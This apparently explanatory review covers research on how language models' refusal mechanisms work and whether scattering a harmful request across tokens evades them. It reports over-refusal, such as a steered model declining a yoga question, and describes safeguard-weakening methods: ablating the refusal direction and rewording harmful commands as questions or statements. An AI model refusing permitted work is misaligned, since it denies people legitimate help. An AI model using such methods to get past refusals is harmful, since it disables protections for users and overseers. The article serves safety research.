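# Whether language models' refusal mechanisms respond to harmful requests scattered across separate tokens

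## How refusal works inside a model and what it means to scatter a request

Developers train chat models to hold a conversation and to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with poisoning a neighbour. Over the past few years, researchers have traced much of this refusal behaviour to particular parts of the network. They have found directions in the model's internal numbers, and patterns of activity, that grow stronger on harmful requests and cause a refusal when an experimenter amplifies them. Much of that work used ordinary requests, in which the words that carry the harm appear together. A scattered request has the same meaningful parts, but with other text between them. Whether the refusal mechanism still responds to it depends on how the model combines separate pieces of text into one request.

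### Tokens, attention and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model), and each layer adds something to the vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. What a layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it.

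Each layer has two parts. Without the layer numbers, the description that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, give of them comes down to this:

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(x_1, \dots, x_i), \qquad x_i' = \tilde{x}_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i)$$

The layer takes in the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ and passes on $x_i'$. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a block of artificial neurons) takes in only the vector at position $i$, so if the vector at "bread" contains no information about "bake", an MLP at that position can't add it. Attention takes in every vector from the first position through position $i$. It is the only part of the network that carries information from one token to another, so the model needs it to combine separate words.

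An attention layer consists of several parallel heads. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with key vectors from that position and every earlier one. Closer matches get larger weights, and the weights add up to one. The head then uses these weights to mix information from those positions and adds the result to the vector at the current position. A head can therefore draw on distant tokens, although a trained head may well favour nearby ones.

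Attention only runs backwards, though, so the model cannot combine "bake" and "bread" before the position of whichever comes later. Combining them also takes layers, and if it happens at layer 30 of 32, almost no layers remain to act on the result.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku combines separate words into a request it refuses. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network that re-expresses the model's MLP activity as 30 million features, patterns of activation that often stand for a concept a person can name. When they asked the model directly about making a bomb, the word "bomb" activated features for bombs and weapons. In a step called composition, those features combined with the word "make" to activate features for *making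 a bomb*. Activity then spread to features for dangerous weapon requests, to features for harmful requests in general, and finally to the opening word of the refusal.

In the same study, Lindsey and colleagues suggest where this chain comes from. Features for specific dangers, such as backdoors in computer security, were active mostly on ordinary text of the kind models learn from before they are trained as assistants. The general "harmful request" features were active mainly in conversations. When the researchers trained their feature-finding network on ordinary text alone, it contained very few refusal features. They hypothesize that a model learns many separate concepts of harm early on and that later safety training connects these to refusal. Their evidence comes from one 2024 model, and they estimate that their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts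 they tried.

### The refusal direction

Chat software wraps each request in a template. A marker opens the user's turn, the request follows, and a few more tokens close the turn and open the assistant's. At those closing tokens, the model can attend to the whole request and is about to produce the first token of its reply. These last positions are the generation boundary, where researchers usually read the refusal signal, though they differ slightly on which tokens to use. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, use the last two tokens before the reply. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, use the last five tokens of the template, reasoning that these tokens pick up little of the request's subject matter and occur as the model prepares its first word.

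There is decent evidence that the end of the prompt is a good place to look for refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in a post on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, report that deleting the template tokens after a harmful instruction makes models refuse it much less often. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that "harmful request" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are often active at the line breaks between the user's request and the assistant's turn. The pattern also holds for newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), a probe (a small classifier trained on internal activations) predicted from the first reasoning token whether the model would refuse. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.76 and 0.88, where guessing gives 0.5, and the signal spiked at the end of the prompt.

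The idea of a refusal direction, in the form that most later work uses, comes from Arditi and colleagues. They took 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, ran a chat model on all of them, and recorded the residual stream at the template tokens after the instruction. For each of these positions and each layer they averaged the vectors from the harmful prompts, averaged the vectors from the harmless prompts, and subtracted:

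$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Averaging removes most of what is specific to individual prompts, and subtracting removes what the two groups share, such as being instructions in English. The resulting vector points from the typical harmless prompt to the typical harmful one. Each combination of position and layer gives one candidate, and the researchers kept the one that did best on a further 32 prompts of each kind. Removing the candidate should stop the model from refusing, and adding it should make the model refuse, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

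With $\hat{r}$ as the same vector scaled to length one, the number $\hat{r}^{\top}x$ measures how far an activation $x$ points along the direction. This is the projection, and researchers who say that a prompt "activates" the refusal direction mean that this number is high. A high projection alone would only be a correlation, so Arditi and colleagues intervened. To ablate the direction they subtracted it from every activation, at every layer and every position:

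$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

To steer towards refusal they did the opposite and added $r$ to the activations at the layer it came from, again at all positions.

They did this in 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. Ablating the direction reduced refusals and led the models to produce unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless instructions too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga and wrote that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful."

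That is strong evidence that the direction takes part in causing refusal, but what it represents is less clear. Arditi and colleagues concede that it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself, and later researchers doubt that a single direction is the whole mechanism. Arditi and colleagues also used plain instructions as prompts, so their experiment leaves open whether a scattered request moves a model along the same direction. Their results for Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of the models, are still relevant to scattering. The eight attention heads that wrote most strongly to the refusal direction at the last position normally drew on the part of the prompt that contains the instruction. At least in that model, then, attention gathers some of the refusal signal directly from the words of the request.

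Later work made the method less dependent on stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained an expression such as "I'm sorry", and used a separate classifier to check for harmful content. Siu and colleagues computed the same difference of averages in eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, but chose among the candidate directions using only activations. They selected the direction that, when added, made the activations for harmless prompts most similar to those for harmful ones and, when removed, did the reverse.

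The signal also varies in strength. Zhang and colleagues built their direction differently, by adding either an alarming word or a neutral one to the end of the same prompts and averaging the difference at the boundary. In eight models, they then added 1.5 times that average shift to otherwise unchanged prompts, and refusals rose by 4 to 39 percentage points depending on the model. Adding half as much always raised refusals by less. So scattering a request could make a model refuse less often even if it only weakened the signal slightly.

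### Four ways of spreading out a request

Papers that break up or disguise requests do rather different things to them, and the differences matter for what a result can show.

A writer can distribute the letters of one word over several other words, as in an acrostic. A common word is usually a single token, so no token position starts with a vector for the hidden word. The model has to recover a letter from each of several tokens, combine the letters and recognise the word they spell. Lindsey and colleagues studied such a case, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku began to answer and refused only after its first sentence.

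Separating whole words, the plainest sense of "scattered", is a milder change. For example, the main words of the request "fold a paper boat" can be spread among unrelated ones to give "fold Tuesday drizzle paper northerly mild boat". Each meaningful word still has its own token and starting vector. A mechanism that responds to single words is therefore unaffected, one that responds to the familiar phrase no longer has anything to respond to, and one that responds to the meaning depends on whether attention can pick out the three words and combine them. This makes word separation the most useful test for telling the possible explanations apart.

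In a long document, the scattered pieces can be whole clauses. One clause names a material on page two, another asks for instructions on page forty, and each reads normally in its place. The model can combine the words within a clause locally, but connecting the clauses is harder. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) describes related tests, in which harmful material made up between 5% and 50% of the prompt and appeared at the beginning, middle or end. However, that material was toxic or hateful text for the model to detect, not a single request divided among distant places.

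Finally, two items can be harmless separately and dangerous together. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. It refused because mixing them produces chloramine, a toxic gas, though it would advertise either product alone. The two words are almost adjacent in that prompt, so attention doesn't have to connect distant tokens, but the model has to supply a fact that the prompt leaves out. The refusal shows that the mechanism can respond to a combination, but not whether it would still do so if the two products were far apart.

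### What it means for refusal to "fire"

Saying that refusal "fires" on a scattered request can refer to three different events. A feature for harm may become active somewhere in the network, perhaps at the position of one alarming word. The projection on the refusal direction may rise at the generation boundary. Or the model may refuse in its visible reply. These events tend to happen together on a blunt harmful request, so they are easy to treat as one.

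A model can represent a request as harmful internally and still answer it. Zhao and colleagues found that when a model answers a harmful request, its internal state at the last token of the instruction still resembles its state for other harmful requests, but at the last token of the template it resembles its state for requests it accepts. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) studied models that skip some of their layers to save computation. Harmful intent was already detectable in earlier layers, but running or skipping one later layer could determine whether the answer was safe. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) reports a similar result for requests with altered spelling, rather than scattered ones. Models failed to refuse 82% of the requests whose meaning they could recover.

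A model can also refuse when there is no harmful request, as it did with yoga after a strong push along the refusal direction. It can also apologise for reasons unrelated to safety. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that are on by default in conversations and that familiar names and topics suppress. When asked which sport an unknown person plays, the model apologised in much the same words it uses to refuse dangerous requests. This complicates experiments on scattering, because a model might apologise when it cannot make sense of a jumbled prompt, and a count of stock phrases would score that apology as a safety refusal.

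A model can also refuse after it has begun to reply. It can attend to the request again from each token it writes, so it may combine the request's parts partway through the reply. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports that AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, sometimes refused a harmful task immediately and sometimes only after several steps. By then an agent may already have run searches or taken other actions. Measuring at the boundary before the first reply would miss a refusal that forms later, and the final text doesn't show when a refusal formed.

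Three views of what triggers refusal fit at least some of these findings. The first is that refusal responds to particular words and familiar phrasing, which would explain why Zhang and colleagues could get a model to refuse harmless prompts more often by adding a single word at the end. The second is that it responds to the meaning of the whole request, as the bleach and ammonia case suggests. Scattering should then make little difference as long as the model can still work out the request. The third is that refusal responds to meaning, but only if attention has combined the parts into one representation early enough for the rest of the network to act on it before the reply begins.

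## The view that refusal responds to particular words and familiar phrasing

On this view, a chat model learns to refuse from the wording of its training examples, much as a spam filter learns to block email. Developers train it on harmful requests paired with refusals, and many of those requests are short commands that name something dangerous. On such data, the rule "refuse when these words appear in this kind of sentence" works about as well as "refuse when the request is harmful". It also needs less computation, because the word "bomb" has its own vector from the first layer, whereas the harmfulness of a request usually depends on how several words fit together. If training rewards both rules equally, the model may well learn the one that needs less computation.

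On this view, whether a scattered request triggers refusal depends on which cues the scattering leaves intact. If refusal responds to dangerous words, a request that keeps those words whole should still raise the refusal signal, however much text separates them, even if the model can't work out the request or the words don't form one. But if the writer has broken the dangerous words into letters, or if refusal depends on a sentence form that scattering destroys, the signal should stay low even when the model understands what the user wants. Both a refusal and a failure to refuse can therefore fit the view, which makes it hard to refute unless researchers state in advance which cues remain.

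### How training could tie refusal to wording

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, created and measured such a link. They trained a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything on harmful requests paired with refusals. They then used GPT-4o to remove the harmful part of each training request. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about how to retrieve documents from an office filing cabinet legally.

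The model refused about 4% of these remainders before the training and 71% after it. Refusals made up a fifth of the training objective, and helpful answers to harmless requests made up the rest. When the researchers reworded the remainders in three steps, each further from the original, refusals fell to 45% at the last step.

Some of that rise probably reflects a general readiness to refuse, since one of the trained models also refused 96% of grade-school maths problems. The fall from 71% to 45% is better evidence for a link to wording because the same model answered both versions, although the furthest rewordings also lost some of the content. The researchers also weakened the link by replacing about 22,000 general harmless requests with 248 built from the remainders, which cut refusals of the maths problems to 1%. Compliance with harmful requests rose a little, from 1% to 8% on one benchmark.

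### A single irrelevant word

To test whether finished models have this sensitivity, Zhang and colleagues used 321 harmful prompts that Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, answered at least some of the time. They inserted one word from a list of 99 harm-related words at the start, middle or end of each prompt and changed nothing else. The inserted word had no role in the request. The model responded to each version ten times, and another model judged whether each response contained a refusal.

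Refusals rose by 32 percentage points with the word at the start, 18 in the middle and 30 at the end. In a separate chat, the researchers asked the model to name the word that someone had inserted by accident. The increases were almost the same on the prompts where it could reliably do so, so the word made the model refuse more often even when it could recognise that the word didn't belong.

The researchers repeated the test on eight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families, using 130 prompts that all eight had answered at least some of the time. A harm word at the end raised refusals in every model, by 10 to 49 points. Other positions often had less effect. In Llama-3.2-3B, the increase was 29 points at the end, 10 at the start and 8 in the middle, and in the smallest Qwen model only a harm word at the end had a clear effect. This matters for scattered requests because their dangerous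 words will often be in the middle.

A separate experiment examined what such a word does inside the model. The researchers combined 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words, each a harm word and a neutral one of similar length, such as "bomb" and "garden". They appended each word to each prompt and recorded the residual stream $h$ at the generation boundary. For prompt $p$ and word pair $w$, the difference between the two versions splits into four parts:

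$$D_{pw} = h_{pw}^{\text{harm}} - h_{pw}^{\text{neutral}} = \mu + A_p + B_w + I_{pw}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average shift over all prompts and words, $A_p$ is what the prompt adds to it, $B_w$ is what the word adds, and $I_{pw}$ is the part that depends on the particular combination of prompt and word. If each harm word acted in its own way, $B_w$ would be large and $\mu$ small. In Qwen3.5-4B, the shared shift $\mu$ accounted for 30% of the total (measured in squared length) and the word-specific part for 15%, so different harm words push the model's state in much the same direction. At the position of the harm word, however, 70% to 88% of the difference was specific to the word, and it barely predicted refusal. The shared shift appears only later in the computation.

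To check that the direction wasn't specific to their chosen prompts and words, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt it from some of them and tested it on the others. The new combinations shifted the model along the direction 95% of the time, and larger shifts tended to go with larger increases in refusal. When the researchers subtracted 1.5 times the average shift from prompts ending in a harm word, they removed 41% to 92% of the increase in refusal that the word had caused. Random directions of the same size changed refusal rates by at most 2 points.

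This is strong evidence that a word can raise the refusal signal without forming a phrase with its neighbours, as the word view predicts for a scattered request. But the original requests were harmful and stayed in one piece, so the experiment did not test scattered requests. The researchers also appended words they had measured as especially strong to 20 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. Refusals rose by 37 points more than with neutral words, but in nearly 99% of the refusals the reply treated the added word as part of the user's request. The model may have interpreted the prompt as a harmful request and refused that, which a mechanism that responds to meaning would also do.

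Replacing a word avoids part of this problem, since a synonym should leave the request unchanged. Zhang and colleagues took harmless prompts that models wrongly refused from OR-Bench, a collection of safe prompts written to look unsafe, and replaced one word in each with a less alarming synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points depending on the model, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2. However, a separate AI judge accepted only 61% of the rewrites as the same request. On the accepted rewrites, refusals fell by 2 to 16 points. Wording therefore seems to affect refusals on its own, though by less than the first figures suggest.

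### Commands and other sentence forms

On this view, refusal also responds to familiar phrasing. Most harmful requests in safety tests are phrased as commands. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms, including questions and statements, without changing what they asked for. They gave all eight versions to 16 models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, ten times each, and measured the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer. That share was 15 to 71 percentage points higher for each model's worst form than for commands.

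Because one harmful answer in ten attempts is enough to count, the gap looks larger than it would be for someone who asks once. For Gemma-2 2B, the model the researchers examined most closely, the gap was 60 points on this measure and 24 points when the model gave one fixed answer.

They next looked for the internal cause. Using a network that breaks activations down into features, they searched the early layers of Gemma-2 2B for features that both feed the refusal signal and respond to grammar. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the projection on the refusal direction, measured at layer 15. For a feature with direction $d_i$ in an earlier layer, they computed

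$$RG_i = d_i \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{R}$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{R}$ gives the direction in which changing the earlier layer's activations would raise $\mathcal{R}$ fastest. A feature that points the same way gets a high score, because strengthening it should strengthen the refusal signal. The researchers computed the scores on harmful prompts that the model had answered and kept only features whose activity differed between commands and another grammatical form in unrelated text.

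One of these, feature 3347 in layer 5, appears to respond to imperative verbs, according to an automatically generated description. Amplifying it made the model refuse every harmful non-command that it had previously answered (between 2 and 24 for each form), while amplifying randomly chosen features by the same amount produced a refusal in only 18% of cases. Amplifying feature 3347 also made the model refuse about half to two-thirds of the harmless requests on similar subjects that it had answered. Weakening the feature on harmful commands had much less effect, with the model giving a harmless answer in 23% of cases and a harmful one in 8%.

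Klerings and colleagues compare this to a soft AND-gate, in which command form and harmful content together trigger a refusal. A command alone isn't enough, since three of the larger models refused 60 everyday commands 1% of the time or less. The researchers also suggest that command form is necessary for refusal, but their results don't support that. Without steering, Gemma-2 2B still refused between 76 and 98 of the 100 harmful requests in each of the other forms. Command form seems to add to a refusal signal that harmful content can often produce without it.

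Training data is a likely explanation. In the datasets that developers used to train three open model families as assistants, 59% to 87% of prompts ending in either a command or a question ended in a command. To test whether such an imbalance matters, the researchers first trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with safety examples written only as commands. The model then gave no harmful answers to the test commands, but for the worst of the other forms, 85% of requests still drew at least one harmful answer in ten attempts, compared with 90% without any safety examples. When the safety examples took varied forms, that figure fell to 8%, but the figure for commands rose from zero to 23%.

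All eight versions were complete sentences, so these results don't show what happens when other text breaks a sentence apart. But if command form does add to the refusal signal, scattering a request could weaken that signal even if every dangerous word remained.

### Classifiers that learn the wording

Research on probes is often cited in support of the word view. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. On new prompts from the same datasets, accuracy was about 98% or higher. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the malicious prompts while keeping their grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". These texts were harmless, but the probes classified only 8% to 37% of them correctly and flagged the rest as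 malicious. (The figures were 18% to 37% for Gemma-3-4B when the harmless training prompts came from a dataset called Dolly.)

The harmless texts no longer contained the dangerous words, so the probes must have been responding to something else. When GPT-4o reworded those texts into different sentence patterns, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The probes also responded to individual words, wrongly flagging 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a test set that includes questions such as how to kill a Python process. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the original datasets, so the probes could have done well in training without detecting anything beyond these.

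But a probe is separate from the model's refusal mechanism. It uses whatever distinguishes its training examples most easily, even if the model's activations also contain better information. When Wang and colleagues asked the same models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models were right at least 96% of the time. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because it used ordinary datasets, not the altered texts that had misled the probes.

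In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) ran a more demanding test on 450 pairs of requests. Each pair shared a topic and had similar phrasing, but one request asked for harmful help and the other for legitimate help. Schwarz built a harmfulness score for each of five models from the average difference between harmful prompts and unrelated harmless ones, taking the highest value across token positions, and applied it to the pairs. The score's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, was at least 0.996 on broad data but between 0.70 and 0.86 on the main set of 70 pairs. A cutoff that caught nearly all of the harmful requests in that set also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

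Training on the matched pairs restored the distinction in the three models where Schwarz tried it. So the activations contained the difference between harmful and legitimate requests, but a direction built from broad data mostly missed it. Arditi and colleagues built their refusal direction from a similarly broad contrast. They showed that it affects refusal, but a high projection on such a direction could still partly reflect a prompt's topic or wording. This would also apply to scattered prompts.

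### How the signal gets from the word to the refusal

Some researchers have tried to identify the parts of a model that notice a dangerous word. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, used 51 pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as a request to explain how to make a "bomb" or a "model" from everyday items. In six open models, they scored each attention head $h$ in layer $\ell$ by how much more attention the last input token paid to the changed word when that word was harmful:

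$$D_{\ell,h} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\big(a_t^{\text{harm}} - a_t^{\text{neut}}\big)\right]$$

$T$ is the set of positions where the two prompts differ, $a_t^{\text{harm}}$ and $a_t^{\text{neut}}$ are the head's attention weights from the last token to position $t$ in the harmful and neutral prompts, and the average is over all pairs. The researchers call the heads with the highest scores harmful detection heads. They found two other kinds of component by comparing the model's internal states when it wrote refusals and when it wrote helpful replies. Refusal heads are attention heads whose output points strongly towards the refusal states, and safety neurons are MLP neurons whose output does the same.

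To test whether these parts form a chain, Chu and colleagues copied the output of the detection heads from the neutral prompt into the run on the harmful one, leaving everything earlier in the network unchanged. In five of the six models, this closed 20% to 35% of the gap in what the refusal heads contributed. Copying the output from the harmful prompt into the neutral run closed 39% to 71%. In Llama 3 the effects were only 1% and 18%, so that model may rely on another route.

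However, a single word makes the difference between harmful and harmless in each pair, so this method selects heads that attend to that word. A head that combined evidence from several distant words, none of them alarming on its own, could contribute a lot to refusal and still get a low score. Finding these detection heads therefore doesn't show that refusal depends mainly on single words. Besides, replacing "bomb" with "model" changes the request's meaning as well as its wording.

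Zhang and colleagues found what looks like the opposite result for attention. In Qwen3.5-4B, the heads at the end of the user's turn paid no more attention to a harm word than to its neutral partner. MLPs contributed 73% of the shift along the researchers' direction, Gated DeltaNet layers contributed 24%, and attention heads reading the harm word directly contributed 1%. Nearly all of the shift arose from layer 18 of 32 onwards. Gated DeltaNet layers replace ordinary attention in 24 of the model's 32 layers and carry information forward in a running memory, so they are a second way for information to travel between tokens.

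The two results can both be true. Chu and colleagues picked out the heads whose attention rose the most, whereas Zhang and colleagues added up the attention of all 128 heads, which could hide a rise in a few. The harm word was also the object of the request in Chu's study but a stray word at the end in Zhang's. The 1% figure, moreover, covers only what attention writes directly along the refusal direction. An MLP at the boundary can get information about an earlier word only through attention or a DeltaNet layer, and that information need not point towards refusal when it arrives. The information available to the attention heads at the word's position distinguished harm words from neutral ones with 92% to 98% accuracy.

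A reasonable guess is that the attention and DeltaNet layers carry a description of the word forward and that later MLPs use it to promote refusal. This is compatible with Chu and colleagues' finding that removing safety neurons weakened the refusal heads even more than removing detection heads did. If so, distance alone need not stop a dangerous word from contributing to refusal. Neither experiment shows whether the late MLPs work from a collection of separate words or from a request that earlier layers have already put together.

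### Sensitivity to words does not exclude sensitivity to meaning

Defenders of the meaning view can accept nearly all of these findings. A prompt that contains "bomb" is more likely to be harmful than one that doesn't, so a mechanism that estimates how harmful the whole request is should also react to the word. The two views make different predictions when the same word appears in both harmful and harmless requests.

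Several results from the same studies suggest that meaning plays a role in refusal. The safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest share the word "kill", yet the direction that Zhang and colleagues built from appended words separated them with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.998. They also measured how far each of 71,583 words moved Qwen3.5-4B along that direction. "Hack" ranked in the 99th percentile and "bomb" in the 97th on harmless prompts that the model tended to refuse, but they ranked in the 49th and 70th on clearly harmless prompts. If the mechanism only matched words against a list, their ranks would be the same in both settings.

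The detection heads show a similar pattern. In the three models where Chu and colleagues checked, the signal from these heads was about three to four times as strong on harmful prompts as on OR-Bench prompts, which are safe but look harmful. The two sets of prompts also differ in style, so this comparison isolates harm less well than the one with "kill".

Models may need more layers to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones with similar wording. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained probes on English prompts to separate the unsafe prompts in XSTest from the safe ones that resemble them. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.997, almost as high as when the harmless prompts were unrelated, but the best layer moved from 13 to 23 of 28. In Aya-Expanse-8B, it moved from 3 to 20 of 32. With scores this close to perfect, a few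 prompts could determine which layer scores highest. A probe might also succeed by learning that "kill" is harmless next to "Python process", which requires combining words but not much understanding.

Balani and Panda applied the English probes for Qwen2.5-7B to translations of the prompts. In Amharic, the AUROC was still 0.977 when the harmless prompts were unrelated to the harmful ones, but only 0.561, not far above chance, when they looked alike. Poor translation may explain some of that drop, and the model may also represent the distinction differently in Amharic, in a way an English probe would miss. Still, scattering could have a similar effect, preserving the signal from alarming words while weakening whatever distinguishes a harmful request from a harmless one. The model might then refuse a scattered harmful request only because of its alarming words. Researchers could test this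 by scattering the same words through a harmless prompt and checking whether the model refuses that too.

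## The view that refusal responds to the meaning of the whole request

If refusal responds to meaning, a model should use the words of a prompt only to identify what the user wants. It should therefore answer a harmless prompt that has alarming words scattered through it, and refuse a harmful request however far apart its words are. Attention can combine the parts of the request into a description of the task by the end of the prompt, and the model can then recognise the task as harmful.

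### A danger that neither word carries

The clearest case of a refusal that depends on a combination is Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia together, since it will advertise either product alone. Lindsey and colleagues traced the refusal back from its first word, "I", which is how this model usually begins an apology. Features for cleaning, bleach and ammonia activated features for the dangers of mixing household chemicals. Those danger features activated features for harmful requests, then features for situations in which the assistant should refuse, and finally features that promote "I" as the start of a refusal.

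To check this chain, the researchers suppressed one group of features at a time. Without the mixing-danger features, the refusal features became much weaker and the model wrote the advertisement. It still added a warning later, because the suppression didn't cover the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in the model's own reply. Without the general harmful-request features, the model wrote something closer to a public safety announcement, because the mixing-danger features were still active. Without the features that mark the text as a conversation between a human and an assistant, the model immediately gave a warning instead of its usual apology.

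This is good causal evidence that the model refused because of what the two products do together. But it comes from only one prompt, and the researchers had to push the features to negative values two or three times their normal size. The pair is also well known, and the model had features for this specific danger. Its training data therefore probably included many warnings about the two products together, and it may have learned the pair almost as it would learn a phrase. A pair whose danger is less well known would be a harder test.

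### From many specific harms to refusal

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that many features for specific harms may feed a smaller number of general harmful-request features, which then feed refusal. This structure would help a model refuse unfamiliar wordings, because any wording that activates one of the specific features would also activate the same general ones.

The evidence comes from estimates of how strongly features influence one another on average across many prompts. Lindsey and colleagues looked for features that feed into a general harmful-request feature and found ones for assassination, criminals and blackmail. They also analysed 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen features that regularly contributed to refusals and were strongly connected to each other. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, an early post on the refusal direction, had suggested that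 many features feed into a single "should refuse" feature. The features in Claude 3.5 Haiku fell loosely into several groups by meaning, so there is probably more than one such feature.

Open models have a similar arrangement. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) reports that two open chat models have separate sets of features for harm and refusal, and that changing the harm features changes the refusal features. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* searched early layers for the features that would most increase the refusal signal on a given prompt. For a prompt about hugging, the most influential feature was one for sexual content.

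The hugging example fits the meaning view poorly, because the feature reflects something the word can suggest and not necessarily what the user asked for. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* also notes that its features often match the token they are active on. A funnel could therefore start with features for single words and add them up, as the word view predicts. The meaning view is supported only if the model combines words before they enter the funnel, as it did with bleach and ammonia.

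### What safety training adds

Lindsey and colleagues suggested that models learn about harm from ordinary text and that later training connects this knowledge to refusal. Weng, He and colleagues tested that idea on 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026). Each pair consisted of a base model, trained only to continue text, and the chat model made from it.

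They measured two things for every attention and MLP layer. The first was how well a probe could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using only what that layer adds to the residual stream. The second was how much the layer's addition pushes the model towards refusing. For this they converted the residual stream $h$ directly into a score $z_v(h)$ for each possible output token $v$, and compared a set of refusal tokens $\mathcal{R}$ with a set of compliance tokens $\mathcal{C}$:

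$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)}$$

A layer's contribution to refusal is the change in this number from just before the layer to just after it. Subtracting the average change on harmless prompts from the average change on harmful ones leaves the part that depends on whether the prompt is harmful.

Probes could already detect harm in the base models, and chat training did not systematically improve this detection. But the harm-dependent push from MLPs towards refusal grew in all 18 pairs. Before chat training, the MLPs promoted refusal tokens about as much as comparable sets of other tokens (a ratio of 1.1), and afterwards about four times as much, so they were not simply promoting all words more strongly. The last quarter of the network's layers supplied 23% of the MLPs' push towards refusal before chat training and 64%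 after it.

This fits the idea that safety training mostly connects existing knowledge of harm to refusal. Some of the increase is unsurprising, because a model has to learn to begin replies with an apology before any of its layers can promote one. The connection is also easy to weaken. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), further training on harmless data raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of 138 cases.

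The probes may still have detected wording in the base models. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) used more closely matched prompts, made by putting harmful and harmless actions of similar length into the same sentence templates. Probes on five base Mamba models, which have no attention and carry information forward in a running memory, separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. The matching rules out sentence form as an explanation, but the harmful and harmless actions still used different words.

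Researchers disagree about whether attention or MLP layers do more to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Weng and colleagues found that MLPs did more than attention to promote refusal selectively on harmful prompts. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) reports that MLPs push along the refusal direction on both kinds of prompt and that attention supplies most of the difference. The two studies measured different things, which may explain the conflict. Attention may create a difference along the refusal direction, which late MLPs then turn into the words of a refusal. One of Weng and colleagues' experiments supports this: changing the output of earlier attention layers shifted the refusal score, and restoring the later MLPs' original output removed much of that shift. If attention does create the difference, scattering a harmful request across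 separate tokens is most likely to interfere with refusal at the attention stage.

### How the harm signal grows across layers

A model that works out the meaning of a request should need several layers to do it. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, followed the last token of the prompt through the network. At each layer $l$ they computed a harm direction $v_l$ and measured how closely the activation $h_l$ aligned with it:

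$$v_l \propto S_l^{-1}\left(\mu_l^{\text{harm}} - \mu_l^{\text{safe}}\right), \qquad p_l = \frac{h_l \cdot v_l}{\lVert h_l \rVert \, \lVert v_l \rVert}$$

The term in brackets is the difference of averages that Arditi and colleagues used for the refusal direction. The matrix $S_l$ describes how much prompts of the same kind vary, and dividing by it gives less weight to differences that are mostly noise. The result $p_l$ lies between −1 and 1.

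In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the values for harmful prompts were near zero up to about layer 8 of 32, then rose through the middle layers and reached about 0.4 or more in the late ones. Harmless prompts stayed near zero on average. Mohammad and Bayazıt saw the same pattern in Mistral, OLMo and Qwen models. They interpret it as the model processing surface form first and working out intent later.

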